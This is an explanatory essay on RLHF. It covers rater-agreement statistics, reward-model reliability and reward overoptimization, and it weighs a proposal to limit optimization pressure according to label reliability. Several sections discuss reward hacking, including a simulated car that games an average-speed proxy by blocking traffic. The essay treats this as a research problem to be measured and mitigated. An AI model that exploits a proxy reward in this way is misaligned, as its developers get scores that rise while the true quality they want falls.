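# Scaling optimization pressure to the reliability of preference labels

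## Preference labels, rater agreement and optimization pressure

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. They commonly do the further training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, who may be people or other AI systems, compare or score the model's answers, and each judgment is called a preference label. A second model learns to predict these labels, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

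Raters often judge several qualities separately. A dimension is a quality with its own label and its own reward, such as correctness or verbosity. Raters agree much more on some dimensions than on others. Should the level of agreement on a dimension limit how hard developers optimize a model against it? This matters because optimizing against a faulty score can make a model worse while the score goes up.

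*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is an Nvidia dataset of 21,362 responses that raters scored from 0 to 4 on overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last four dimensions come from an earlier dataset, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which defines correctness as the inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors, coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, complexity as intellectual depth, and verbosity as the amount of detail. Agreement among HelpSteer2's raters, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for helpfulness and for correctness, but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity.

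The standard training method does not use those figures. A developer can add up the five scores with equal weights, and training will then reward a point of coherence as much as a point of correctness. HelpSteer2 used unequal weights. Its reward was 0.65 times helpfulness plus 0.8 times correctness plus 0.45 times coherence, with complexity and verbosity left out. HelpSteer2 chose these weights because they best separated good from bad responses on a benchmark, and it does not cite rater agreement as a factor in the choice.

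### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is a model that learns from preference labels to score responses. Where the labels are comparisons, it usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out as follows. Every response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

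P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities. Developers train the reward model on many labeled pairs by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss that shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. A wrong label therefore trains the model to raise the worse response's score relative to the better one's.

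About 40 contractors supplied the human data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For the reward model, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons.

HelpSteer2's labels are scores rather than comparisons, so its reward model learns to predict the raters' score on each of five dimensions. A weighted sum of the five predictions gives a single reward.

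### Optimization pressure and how to measure it

The model in training is the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy. Developers seldom let the policy chase reward without restraint. In the usual formulation, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take as their starting point, training maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

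where π is the policy, π₀ the reference policy and β a number that the developer sets. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. Take a response that the policy produces, compute the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy, and average over many responses. The result is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favors responses that the reference policy would rarely have given. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) A large β keeps the policy close to home.

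The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). If the reward is a weighted sum over dimensions, each dimension enters the exponent with its own weight divided by β. This ratio measures how strongly training optimizes for that dimension. The HelpSteer2 experiments used a single β of 0.003 for all dimensions.

Developers can also apply pressure without training anything. In best-of-n selection they draw n responses from the reference policy, score them all and keep the one with the highest reward. The standard formula for the KL divergence that results is

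log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 4.55 for n = 256. So each further unit of divergence costs more samples than the last. Researchers long treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound, and a close one so long as every single response is improbable enough that the n samples are unlikely to contain repeats. That usually holds for long answers. It fails badly for short ones: with only two possible responses, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

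Optimization pressure is how far training or selection moves the policy toward high reward, usually measured by KL divergence. Training maximizes a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality that developers want. As optimization pressure grows, both rewards rise at first. Then the true reward flattens, peaks and falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This fall in the true reward is called overoptimization, and it is regular enough that researchers have fitted equations to it.

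Lambert considers the problem unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers there split a preference dataset in half, trained one reward model on each half and optimized a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. The check is lenient because both halves came from the same pool of raters and would contain the same habitual mistakes.

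In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a policy by reinforcement learning against a weighted reward. The policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.603 to 0.563, even though correctness had the largest weight in the reward and the highest rater agreement. The team suspected that their training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of the test, but one run on one benchmark cannot settle the cause.

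### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which raters give the same label. It does not correct for chance, so two raters who choose by coin toss will agree on about half of all comparisons.

Cohen's kappa removes that luck. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

To calculate c, we assume that each rater assigns labels at random, in the proportions that rater actually used. Weighted kappa, used for ordered scales, counts larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, a four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The HelpSteer2 figures are quadratic-weighted kappas. The team chose kappa over statistics for larger groups of raters because, with about 1,000 raters, the same few people rarely scored the same set of responses.

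Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among larger groups of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from all raters' pooled labels. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), a study of meeting summaries, uses alpha because it can handle several raters, ordered scales and missing labels.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. Some versions count a rater's habit of scoring everything low as part of the rater variance, and others ignore it.

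Reliability is the share of the variance in labels that comes from differences between the items. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, criticize medical researchers for using "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably. Agreement is how close two raters' labels are, while reliability is how well the labels distinguish the items. In classical test theory, where an observed score is a true score plus an error, reliability is the squared correlation between the observed and the true score. It depends on the items as much as on the raters. The same raters with the same error will show low reliability on a batch of near-identical responses and high reliability on a varied one. Quadratic-weighted kappa began as an agreement statistic, but as Vanbelle and colleagues note, statisticians later showed that it estimates reliability.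 One can therefore read HelpSteer2's kappa of 0.43 for coherence as an estimate that roughly 43% of the variance in the scores comes from the responses and the rest from the raters.

All four statistics compare raters with one another, so they do not measure validity, which is whether a label tracks the quality it is meant to capture.

When one category dominates, chance correction can lower kappa even if raters agree just as often. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of items. If each uses "good" and "bad" equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each says "good" 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to 0.44. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for the use of remembered preferences, provides an extreme case. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items; one accepted all 200 and the other 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, which is also the agreement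 expected by chance, so kappa is exactly 0. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the result is not illogical. Between them, the annotators rejected only one pair, so their labels provide no evidence that they would recognize a bad one.

Coherence in HelpSteer2 looks like a milder case of the same thing. Its average score was 3.64 out of 4, and its standard deviation was 0.65, against 1.27 for helpfulness. Combining those spreads with the kappas gives rater noise of very roughly 0.5 to 0.6 points on both dimensions. On this estimate, the raters were about as precise on coherence as on helpfulness, but coherence varied much less because nearly every response was coherent. The reason for the weak signal makes little difference to the reward model, but it matters for fixing the problem. Better raters would not help much, but including more incoherent responses might.

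### From agreement to a noise rate

Percent agreement on comparisons converts into an error rate, given some assumptions. Suppose that each pair has one truly better response, and that two raters each pick the wrong one with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement A equals (1 − e)² + e², and

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

The label noise rate, e, is the share of labels that are flipped relative to the true preference. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that each flipped about 16% of labels. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports agreement of about 63% for Anthropic's early assistant data, which implies a noise rate of about 25%. The ten-point drop in agreement therefore corresponds to about 50% more flipped labels.

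The Anthropic figure compares the company's researchers with its crowdworkers, and there is little reason to assume that both groups made mistakes at the same rate. The crowdworkers must have got 34% of labels wrong if the researchers got 10% wrong, and 37% if the researchers made no mistakes. The 25% estimate may well be too low for the labels that trained the reward model.

Independence is the more fragile assumption. A shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, such as choosing the more confident of two answers when it is false. Shared errors raise agreement, so the formula counts them as accuracy. Figures from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, allow a partial check. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If errors were independent, using a majority vote of three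 labelers instead of a single labeler should raise agreement with a researcher from 72% to about 79%. It rose to 77%. Shared errors could explain the shortfall, but so could sampling error, since the researchers' figure has a margin of four points. The check also cannot detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

The formula also gives easy and hard pairs the same error rate, which is surely wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people judged 75 comparisons, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and the repeat session allowed a verdict of "about the same", which lowers the rate. But inconsistency this frequent must account for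 a fair part of the disagreement between people. The pattern also fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which close pairs produce split verdicts even when raters are careful. A pair with a score difference of 1.65 would produce the same 73% agreement as a 16% flip rate, and the labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.0% and 66.5% of the time when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, respectively, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave a single overall verdict. These correspond to flip rates of 19%, 21% and 26%. Splitting a judgment into dimensions seems to remove the noise that comes from raters weighing the dimensions differently.

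Developers can also buy reliability by asking more people. If one rater's labels have reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k such raters:

ρ(k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Averaging three raters raises a reliability of 0.43 to 0.69, and one of 0.79 to 0.92. The weaker dimension gains more but is still less reliable, and it needs ten raters to reach the reliability of about 0.88 that the stronger one reaches with two. The formula again requires independent errors, because averaging does not reduce a mistake that all the raters share.

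### Agreement dimension by dimension

Rater agreement in HelpSteer2 changed a lot during the project. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa at each stage, and the last column shows the result of applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the final figures.

| Dimension | Initial collection | After guideline changes | After final filter | Average of three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.92 |
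| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.92 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.69 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.78 |

Some of the improvement is probably real, because the team and its contractor clarified edge cases, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account, but selection also contributed. Three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three were far apart on helpfulness. The team then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. The average of 3.41 raters per response suggests that about a fifth of responses got the two extra raters. The contractor also removed raters who often disagreed with the others, and the final filter dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. About half of all annotations were left out of the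 dataset. This selection would raise measured agreement even if people scored at random, so the final kappas overstate how well a fresh rater would match the surviving labels. Based on the initial kappas, the average of three ratings would have a reliability of 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.38 for coherence.

Two newer datasets include both raw and chance-corrected agreement. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained raters at Amazon score 5,364 responses from nine language models and counted how often all three gave the same score. In *SurveyReview* (2026), a benchmark for systems that evaluate survey papers, two annotators labeled 70 items per dimension.

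| Dataset | Dimension | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiliopoulou and colleagues | Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 |
| | Completeness | 67% | 0.47 |
| | Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 |
| | Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 |
| | Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 |
| | Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 |
| *SurveyReview* | Criticalness | 71% | 0.79 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 79% | 0.77 |
| | Readability | 74% | 0.73 |
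| | Structure | 76% | 0.63 |

The two columns nearly contradict each other. At Amazon, helpfulness and completeness have the lowest raw agreement of the six dimensions and the highest alpha. Conciseness has high raw agreement but almost no alpha, because nearly every response was concise. In *SurveyReview*, annotators disagreed most often about criticalness, but it has the highest alpha. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Two annotators' ratings of a justification's coherence were within one point of each other 92% of the time, but alpha was −0.04.

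Tying optimization to agreement requires choosing a statistic first, and the choice can reverse the order in which dimensions are restrained. Reliability is the better statistic because a reward model learns from differences between responses. If raters unanimously praise every response, it can't learn which one is better. But reliability depends on the batch of responses used to measure it, and may change with a different batch.

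The level of agreement that raters can reach on preferences varies. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a successor to HelpSteer2, reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for overall preference across 40,476 samples. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters relabeled pairs from an older preference dataset. They reached an alpha of 0.25 among themselves and matched the original labels 59% of the time.

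### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is to measure the reliability of the labels behind each reward dimension and use it to set a KL budget, which is the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that training may reach while it raises the reward on that dimension. The budget is the same increasing function of reliability for every dimension, so training stops optimizing a dimension sooner when its labels are less reliable, even if its proxy reward is still rising. The proposal does not specify the shape of the function, but it does assume, as an empirical matter, that the true reward peaks at a smaller KL divergence when the labels are less reliable. If the peak depends mostly on something else, the budget would restrain the wrong dimensions.

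Four rival views accept that overoptimization is a danger but propose other remedies. One is to correct the labels, or the loss that learns from them, and then optimize as hard as before. Another is to measure uncertainty for each response, because an average over a whole dimension hides which responses are doubtful. This can be done with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models whose spread of scores shows where the reward is uncertain. Some critics hold that validity matters rather than agreement, because raters can agree on a shared error. And some researchers treat disagreement as information about what different people value. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement in the classic RLHF datasets to genuine individual preferences, and proposes a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of rewards rather than an average.

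## The case for pressing less where raters agree less

### The reliability ceiling

An unreliable label cannot track quality closely. Write a rater's score as X = T + E, where T is the average score that all possible raters would give the response and E is this one rater's departure from it. Reliability, ρ, is then T's share of the variance in X. Let Q be the quality that developers care about. If E is random with respect to Q, any correlation between the label and Q comes from T alone, so

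corr(X, Q) = √ρ · corr(T, Q) ≤ √ρ

Given HelpSteer2's final kappas, the correlation between a single rater's score and the true value can be at most 0.89 for correctness and 0.66 for coherence. Averaging three raters' scores raises these limits to 0.96 and 0.83.

A label reaches its ceiling only if the average rater is exactly right, and errors that raters share can prevent this. Low reliability therefore proves that a label is weak, but a highly reliable label may still be weak.

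### The best budget under Gaussian noise

Whether to optimize a weak proxy less depends on the benefit and harm of each unit of KL divergence.

Suppose the true quality of the reference policy's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent normal noise. The noise widens the proxy's standard deviation to σ/√ρ, where ρ is the proxy's reliability. Training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's probability by e^(proxy/β). This shifts the mean of the proxy's normal distribution without changing its spread, and a shift of k standard deviations produces a KL divergence of k²/2 nats. A divergence of d nats therefore raises the mean proxy reward by √(2d) standard deviations, or (σ/√ρ) · √(2d).

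Only part of that rise is real. A response that scores one point above average on the proxy is, on average, only ρ points above average in true quality, because luck accounts for the rest. Multiplying the proxy gain by ρ gives

true gain = σ · √ρ · √(2d)

The gain grows without limit, though ever more slowly, so nothing so far tells a developer to stop. The reason to stop is that divergence has costs of its own. A policy that moves far from its starting point may lose fluency, variety or some other quality that no reward dimension covers. If each nat costs β units of true quality, the net benefit is σ√(2ρd) − βd, which is largest at

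d* = ρσ² / (2β²)

The best divergence budget is thus proportional to reliability. A developer who trains on the raw proxy with the same β ends up at a divergence of σ²/(2ρβ²), which is 1/ρ² times the best budget. One factor of 1/ρ arises because noise widens the spread of the proxy, which makes divergence appear to yield more than it does. The other arises because noise reduces the true return on divergence.

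The table works through a hypothetical example with σ = 1 and β = 0.25. I chose both values for convenience, but the overspending factor doesn't depend on either.

| Reliability | Best budget (nats) | Divergence with raw proxy (nats) | Overspending | Net benefit at best budget | Net benefit with raw proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (correctness, three raters) | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.2 times | 1.84 | 1.83 |
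| 0.79 (correctness, one rater) | 6.3 | 10.1 | 1.6 times | 1.58 | 1.47 |
| 0.69 (coherence, three raters) | 5.5 | 11.6 | 2.1 times | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 0.43 (coherence, one rater) | 3.4 | 18.6 | 5.4 times | 0.86 | −0.65 |

With equal true spreads, ordinary training pushes hardest on the least reliable dimension, which is the reverse of what it should do. The excess pressure loses about 7% of the achievable benefit at a reliability of 0.79 and almost none at 0.92. Below 0.5, the net benefit is negative for any values of σ and β, so the developer would have done better not to train on that dimension. If this model is roughly right, reliability budgets matter mainly for the least reliable dimensions.

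The formula also depends on the true variance, σ², which fits the proposal less well. Assuming HelpSteer2's published spreads are for single ratings, the true variance is about 0.18 for coherence and 1.28 for helpfulness. If a point of each is worth the same, the best budget for helpfulness is about 13 times that for coherence, and the difference in reliability accounts for less than a factor of two. A budget that depends on reliability alone would miss most of this difference. It would be correct if developers first rescaled every proxy to a standard deviation of 1 and valued the rescaled units equally, because σ² would then equal ρ and the best budget would be ρ²/(2β²).

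### A guarantee for correlated proxies

Real rewards need not follow a normal distribution. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reach a related conclusion without assuming normality. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the reference policy's behavior. The two rewards may differ by any amount on other behavior. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

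They prove that for any new policy

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

where both standard deviations are those under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved. Take a response that the new policy produces, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, subtract 1, and average over many responses. The theorem requires that the new policy never do anything the reference policy could not do. Language models usually meet this condition, since they give almost every response some tiny probability.

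The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance is 1 − r². When a policy changes, the average of any quantity can shift by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the unexplained part can contribute at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, and the true reward must account for the rest.

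This is also why the theorem uses chi-squared rather than KL divergence. A correlation constrains only variances, and chi-squared divergence converts a variance into a limit on how far an average can move. Getting such a limit from KL divergence would require more information about how often extreme values occur. Laidlaw and colleagues also give a more intuitive reason. If the new policy makes a response 1,000 times more likely, KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself. A chi-squared penalty is therefore much harsher on strange responses that the reference policy would almost never give.

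From the bound they derive a training objective: maximize the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

The penalty grows as the correlation r weakens. Worse proxies do not guarantee larger gains, despite the factor 1/r in the theorem, because the guaranteed gain is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ², which shrinks as r falls.

Rater agreement limits how high r can be. If the proxy is as noisy as a single rater, r is at most √ρ, so λ must be at least σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ), the standard deviation of the rater noise. As a share of the proxy's spread, that is 0.46 for correctness in HelpSteer2 and 0.76 for coherence. In rating points, however, the noise is about the same on both dimensions, so a developer who leaves the scores in their original units would have no reason to penalize coherence more heavily. The theorem supports different penalties only when they are measured relative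 to each dimension's own spread.

It also yields a budget that depends on reliability alone. In the Gaussian example, a KL divergence of d corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of e^(2d) − 1. With r at its ceiling, the guaranteed gain falls to zero at 2.0 nats for a reliability of 0.92, 1.3 nats for 0.79, 1.0 nats for 0.69 and 0.5 nats for 0.43. The budget shrinks as reliability falls, as the proposal requires, but these limits are very cautious. At each limit, *some* true reward with that correlation could have fallen below its starting level, but the true reward in the Gaussian example is still rising.

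### Tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five environments. In a traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was the average speed of all cars and the true reward was a short commute. Without a penalty, the trained car learned to stop on the on-ramp forever, which blocked everyone behind it and let the highway traffic flow quickly. For RLHF, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the best setting for each kind of penalty.

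| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | Best KL penalty | Best chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

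Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did worse in every environment than not optimizing it, and a well-chosen penalty turned the loss into a gain. The advantage of chi-squared over KL divergence is less clear. It was large only in the gridworld, and KL did better on pandemic mitigation. In RLHF the gap in median reward was small, but chi-squared was more consistent across runs. In all five runs, the chi-squared policy beat the reference policy in 52% to 54% of comparisons judged by another language model, while one of the KL policies won only 12%.

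In most of these environments, the penalty worked best when it applied to the whole distribution of situations and actions that a policy reaches, rather than to its choice of action in each situation. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt. They differ in multi-step tasks, where small changes in each choice can add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing only the choices cannot guarantee an improvement in those tasks.

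The experiments leave a large gap in the evidence for reliability budgets because the researchers did not vary the quality of the proxy to see whether the best penalty moved as their formula predicts. Each environment had one proxy, with one correlation, and the researchers found the best penalty by trying many and checking the true reward. The results show that some restraint is better than none, but everyone in this debate already agrees on that.

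Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, come closer to testing the link. They train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. The solution is again a penalized objective, but the penalty is now proportional to √(1 − r²)/r, so it varies more with the quality of the proxy. Moving from the correctness ceiling to the coherence ceiling multiplies the penalty strength by 2.2, compared with 1.6 under the earlier formula. Algebra shows that the worst-case gain reaches zero at the same divergence under both bounds, so the newer method does not extend the safe range.

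Caution lowers the policy's performance somewhat. In the RLHF environment, the reference policy had a true reward of 15.97, the method of Laidlaw and colleagues reached 16.51, and the worst-case method reached 16.32. In the worst case, the worst-case method lost only 0.10 standard deviations of reward, compared with 1.84 for the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Which result matters more depends on how much a developer trusts the gold reward model, because if that model is the true reward, the extra caution only reduced performance.

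Liu and colleagues also trained policies with r set to each value from 0.1 to 0.9. In the tomato gridworld, where the reference policy scored 5.96, policies trained with r from 0.2 to 0.6 scored between 6.65 and 8.24, and the rest scored about 1 or less. One would expect low scores at 0.7 and above, where training relies too heavily on the proxy. The low score at 0.1 is more surprising, since excessive caution should keep a policy close to the reference, and it may reflect some difficulty with the optimization. A wrong estimate of r can therefore be worse than no training. Liu and colleagues say that no principled method exists for choosing r, and suggest estimating it from a sample of cases where the true reward is known.

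This is perhaps the best practical argument for using agreement. Developers rarely know the true reward, but they can always have two people rate the same response. Their agreement gives an upper limit on r, and therefore a lower limit on the penalty. It cannot give an upper limit on the penalty, because r may be far below its own limit. A low kappa is therefore a reason to optimize less, but the theorem does not justify the proposal's larger budgets for dimensions with a high kappa.

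### Why noise alone does not cause a downturn

The proposal assumes that the true reward peaks sooner when labels are less reliable, but in the Gaussian example it never peaks. Noise slows its rise, and only the separate penalty for divergence creates a best stopping point.

Allowing the noise to depend on quality does not change this, so long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens to true quality when one selects only responses whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and then raises the threshold. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average quality of the selected responses eventually rises by

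(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

for each point on the threshold. With c = 0, this is the reliability. They prove the result for cases in which quality varies more than the error does. More generally, the relationship between two jointly normal variables is a straight line, so true quality either rises all the way or falls from the start.

They also show that the correlation between proxy and quality *among the selected responses* shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises, even while average quality keeps climbing. They call this benign. The proxy's failure to rank the best responses correctly is therefore not in itself a reason for a developer to stop raising the threshold.

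*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the point beyond normal distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. The paper proves that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then loosening the KL penalty enough makes true quality arbitrarily high. Independent, light-tailed rater noise therefore cannot explain overoptimization, however low the agreement, so a drop in true quality must come from some other kind of error.

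Heavy-tailed error is one possible reason to optimize less where raters agree less. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses one time in a thousand raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.013 nats. If the error were normal with the same variance, the same rise would require about 1.5 nats. With heavy-tailed error, the policy can get the same rise with arbitrarily little divergence by favoring responses further into the tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the reward is heavy-tailed, and that they can reach very high proxy reward while true quality stays at the level of the reference policy.

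This would be a problem for the proposal as well as for ordinary training, because a KL limit does not constrain a policy whose KL divergence is almost zero. Kwa and colleagues think that training toward a fixed KL limit under heavy-tailed error would probably leave true quality roughly unchanged. They suggest using a bounded or light-tailed reward instead.

The two reward models tested do not seem to have this problem. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed in most of these tests, with one ambiguous result. The best sequence found in a direct search for very high rewards was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot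 rule out heavy tails.

Rater noise is unlikely to cause heavy tails. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, no rater can be wrong by more than four points. Extreme errors would have to come from the reward model's behavior on unusual responses, which agreement between raters doesn't measure.

The other candidate is error that depends on quality in a way a normal distribution does not capture. Kwa and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation for the downturns other researchers observed. They suspect that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike.

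The error need not be biased to do harm. In an example of theirs, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right for responses that are unusually good or bad, but for those within one standard deviation of the average it includes noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality. Select responses above a rising threshold, and average quality climbs to about 0.74, then falls to about 0.32, because the highest scores now go to mediocre responses with lucky errors. (Kwa and colleagues say that it finally returns to 0. By my calculation it creeps back up toward 1, but it remains bounded, which is what their argument requires.)

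This example is the theory's best support for the proposal's empirical assumption. Raters might well agree about excellent and terrible responses and disagree about those in between, and then ordinary disagreement would produce a real downturn. But the example also shows that reliability is the wrong measure of the danger. Its proxy has a reliability of 0.27, and noise with the same total variance, spread evenly over all levels of quality, would give the same reliability but never cause a downturn.

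Outcomes can be worse when error and quality are directly opposed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which excessive optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest where quality is lowest. Raising the threshold then drives quality to its minimum. Quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so even the rule that heavier tails are more dangerous depends on how error and quality are related.

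### From rater noise to reward-model error

The proxy is a reward model trained on thousands of ratings, but the Gaussian budget treats it as an individual rater. HelpSteer2's reward model minimizes the squared difference between its predictions and the labels, so its best possible prediction is the average label, T, rather than any one rater's noisy score. The √ρ ceiling applies to the labels, not to the model, because with enough data the noise averages out and the model can track quality better than the individual raters who supplied its labels.

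With limited data, some of the noise remains. Wang and colleagues used several raters per response for HelpSteer2 because their early tests suggested that agreement between raters was crucial for training. The older HelpSteer dataset had only one. The same 70-billion-parameter model picked the better response in 66.1% of a benchmark's comparisons after training on the older data, and in 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The datasets also differ in other ways, including the prompts and the quality of the responses, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the number of raters.

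The ρ in the budget formula should therefore be the reliability of the reward model's scores. Rater agreement can substitute for it, but it underestimates that reliability if the reward model has had enough data to average out the noise, and overestimates it if the model has added errors.

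## How a limit on a single dimension can be built

KL divergence is a property of a whole policy, because the policy gives each response a single probability no matter how many dimensions raters score it on. A developer therefore can't tell from a finished training run how many nats came from optimizing for coherence. To set a separate KL budget for each dimension, the developer first needs a way to divide the total.

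### Dividing the divergence

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, and training reaches its exact solution, which gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · e^(R/β). The KL divergence from the reference policy is then

KL = (average of R under π) / β − log(average of e^(R/β) under π₀)

Shift R so that its average under the reference policy is zero, and let V be its variance there. If β is large compared with the spread of R, the first term is roughly V/β² and the second roughly V/(2β²), which leaves V/(2β²). The variances of uncorrelated rewards add up, so

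KL ≈ w₁²σ₁²/(2β²) + w₂²σ₂²/(2β²) + …

with one term per dimension, where σ is the standard deviation of that dimension's reward. If the rewards are jointly normal, the formula is exact at any strength. A budget of b nats for a dimension therefore fixes its weight at w = β√(2b)/σ, and a quarter of the budget means half the weight.

The σ in the formula is the spread among responses to the *same* prompt. A reward that varies only between prompts adds the same amount to every response to a given prompt, so it puts no pressure on the policy. HelpSteer2's published standard deviations pool all prompts, so a developer would have to measure σ by scoring several responses to each prompt.

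### Correlated dimensions

Helpfulness and correctness tend to rise and fall together, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. With two correlated rewards the total becomes

KL ≈ b₁ + b₂ + 2c√(b₁b₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the costs of optimizing each reward alone and c is their correlation. Take budgets of 2 nats each and a correlation of 0.9. The policy ends up at 7.6 nats instead of 4, and there is no principled way to assign the other 3.6 nats to one dimension or the other. If the two rewards pull against each other, with a correlation of −0.5, the total is only 2 nats.

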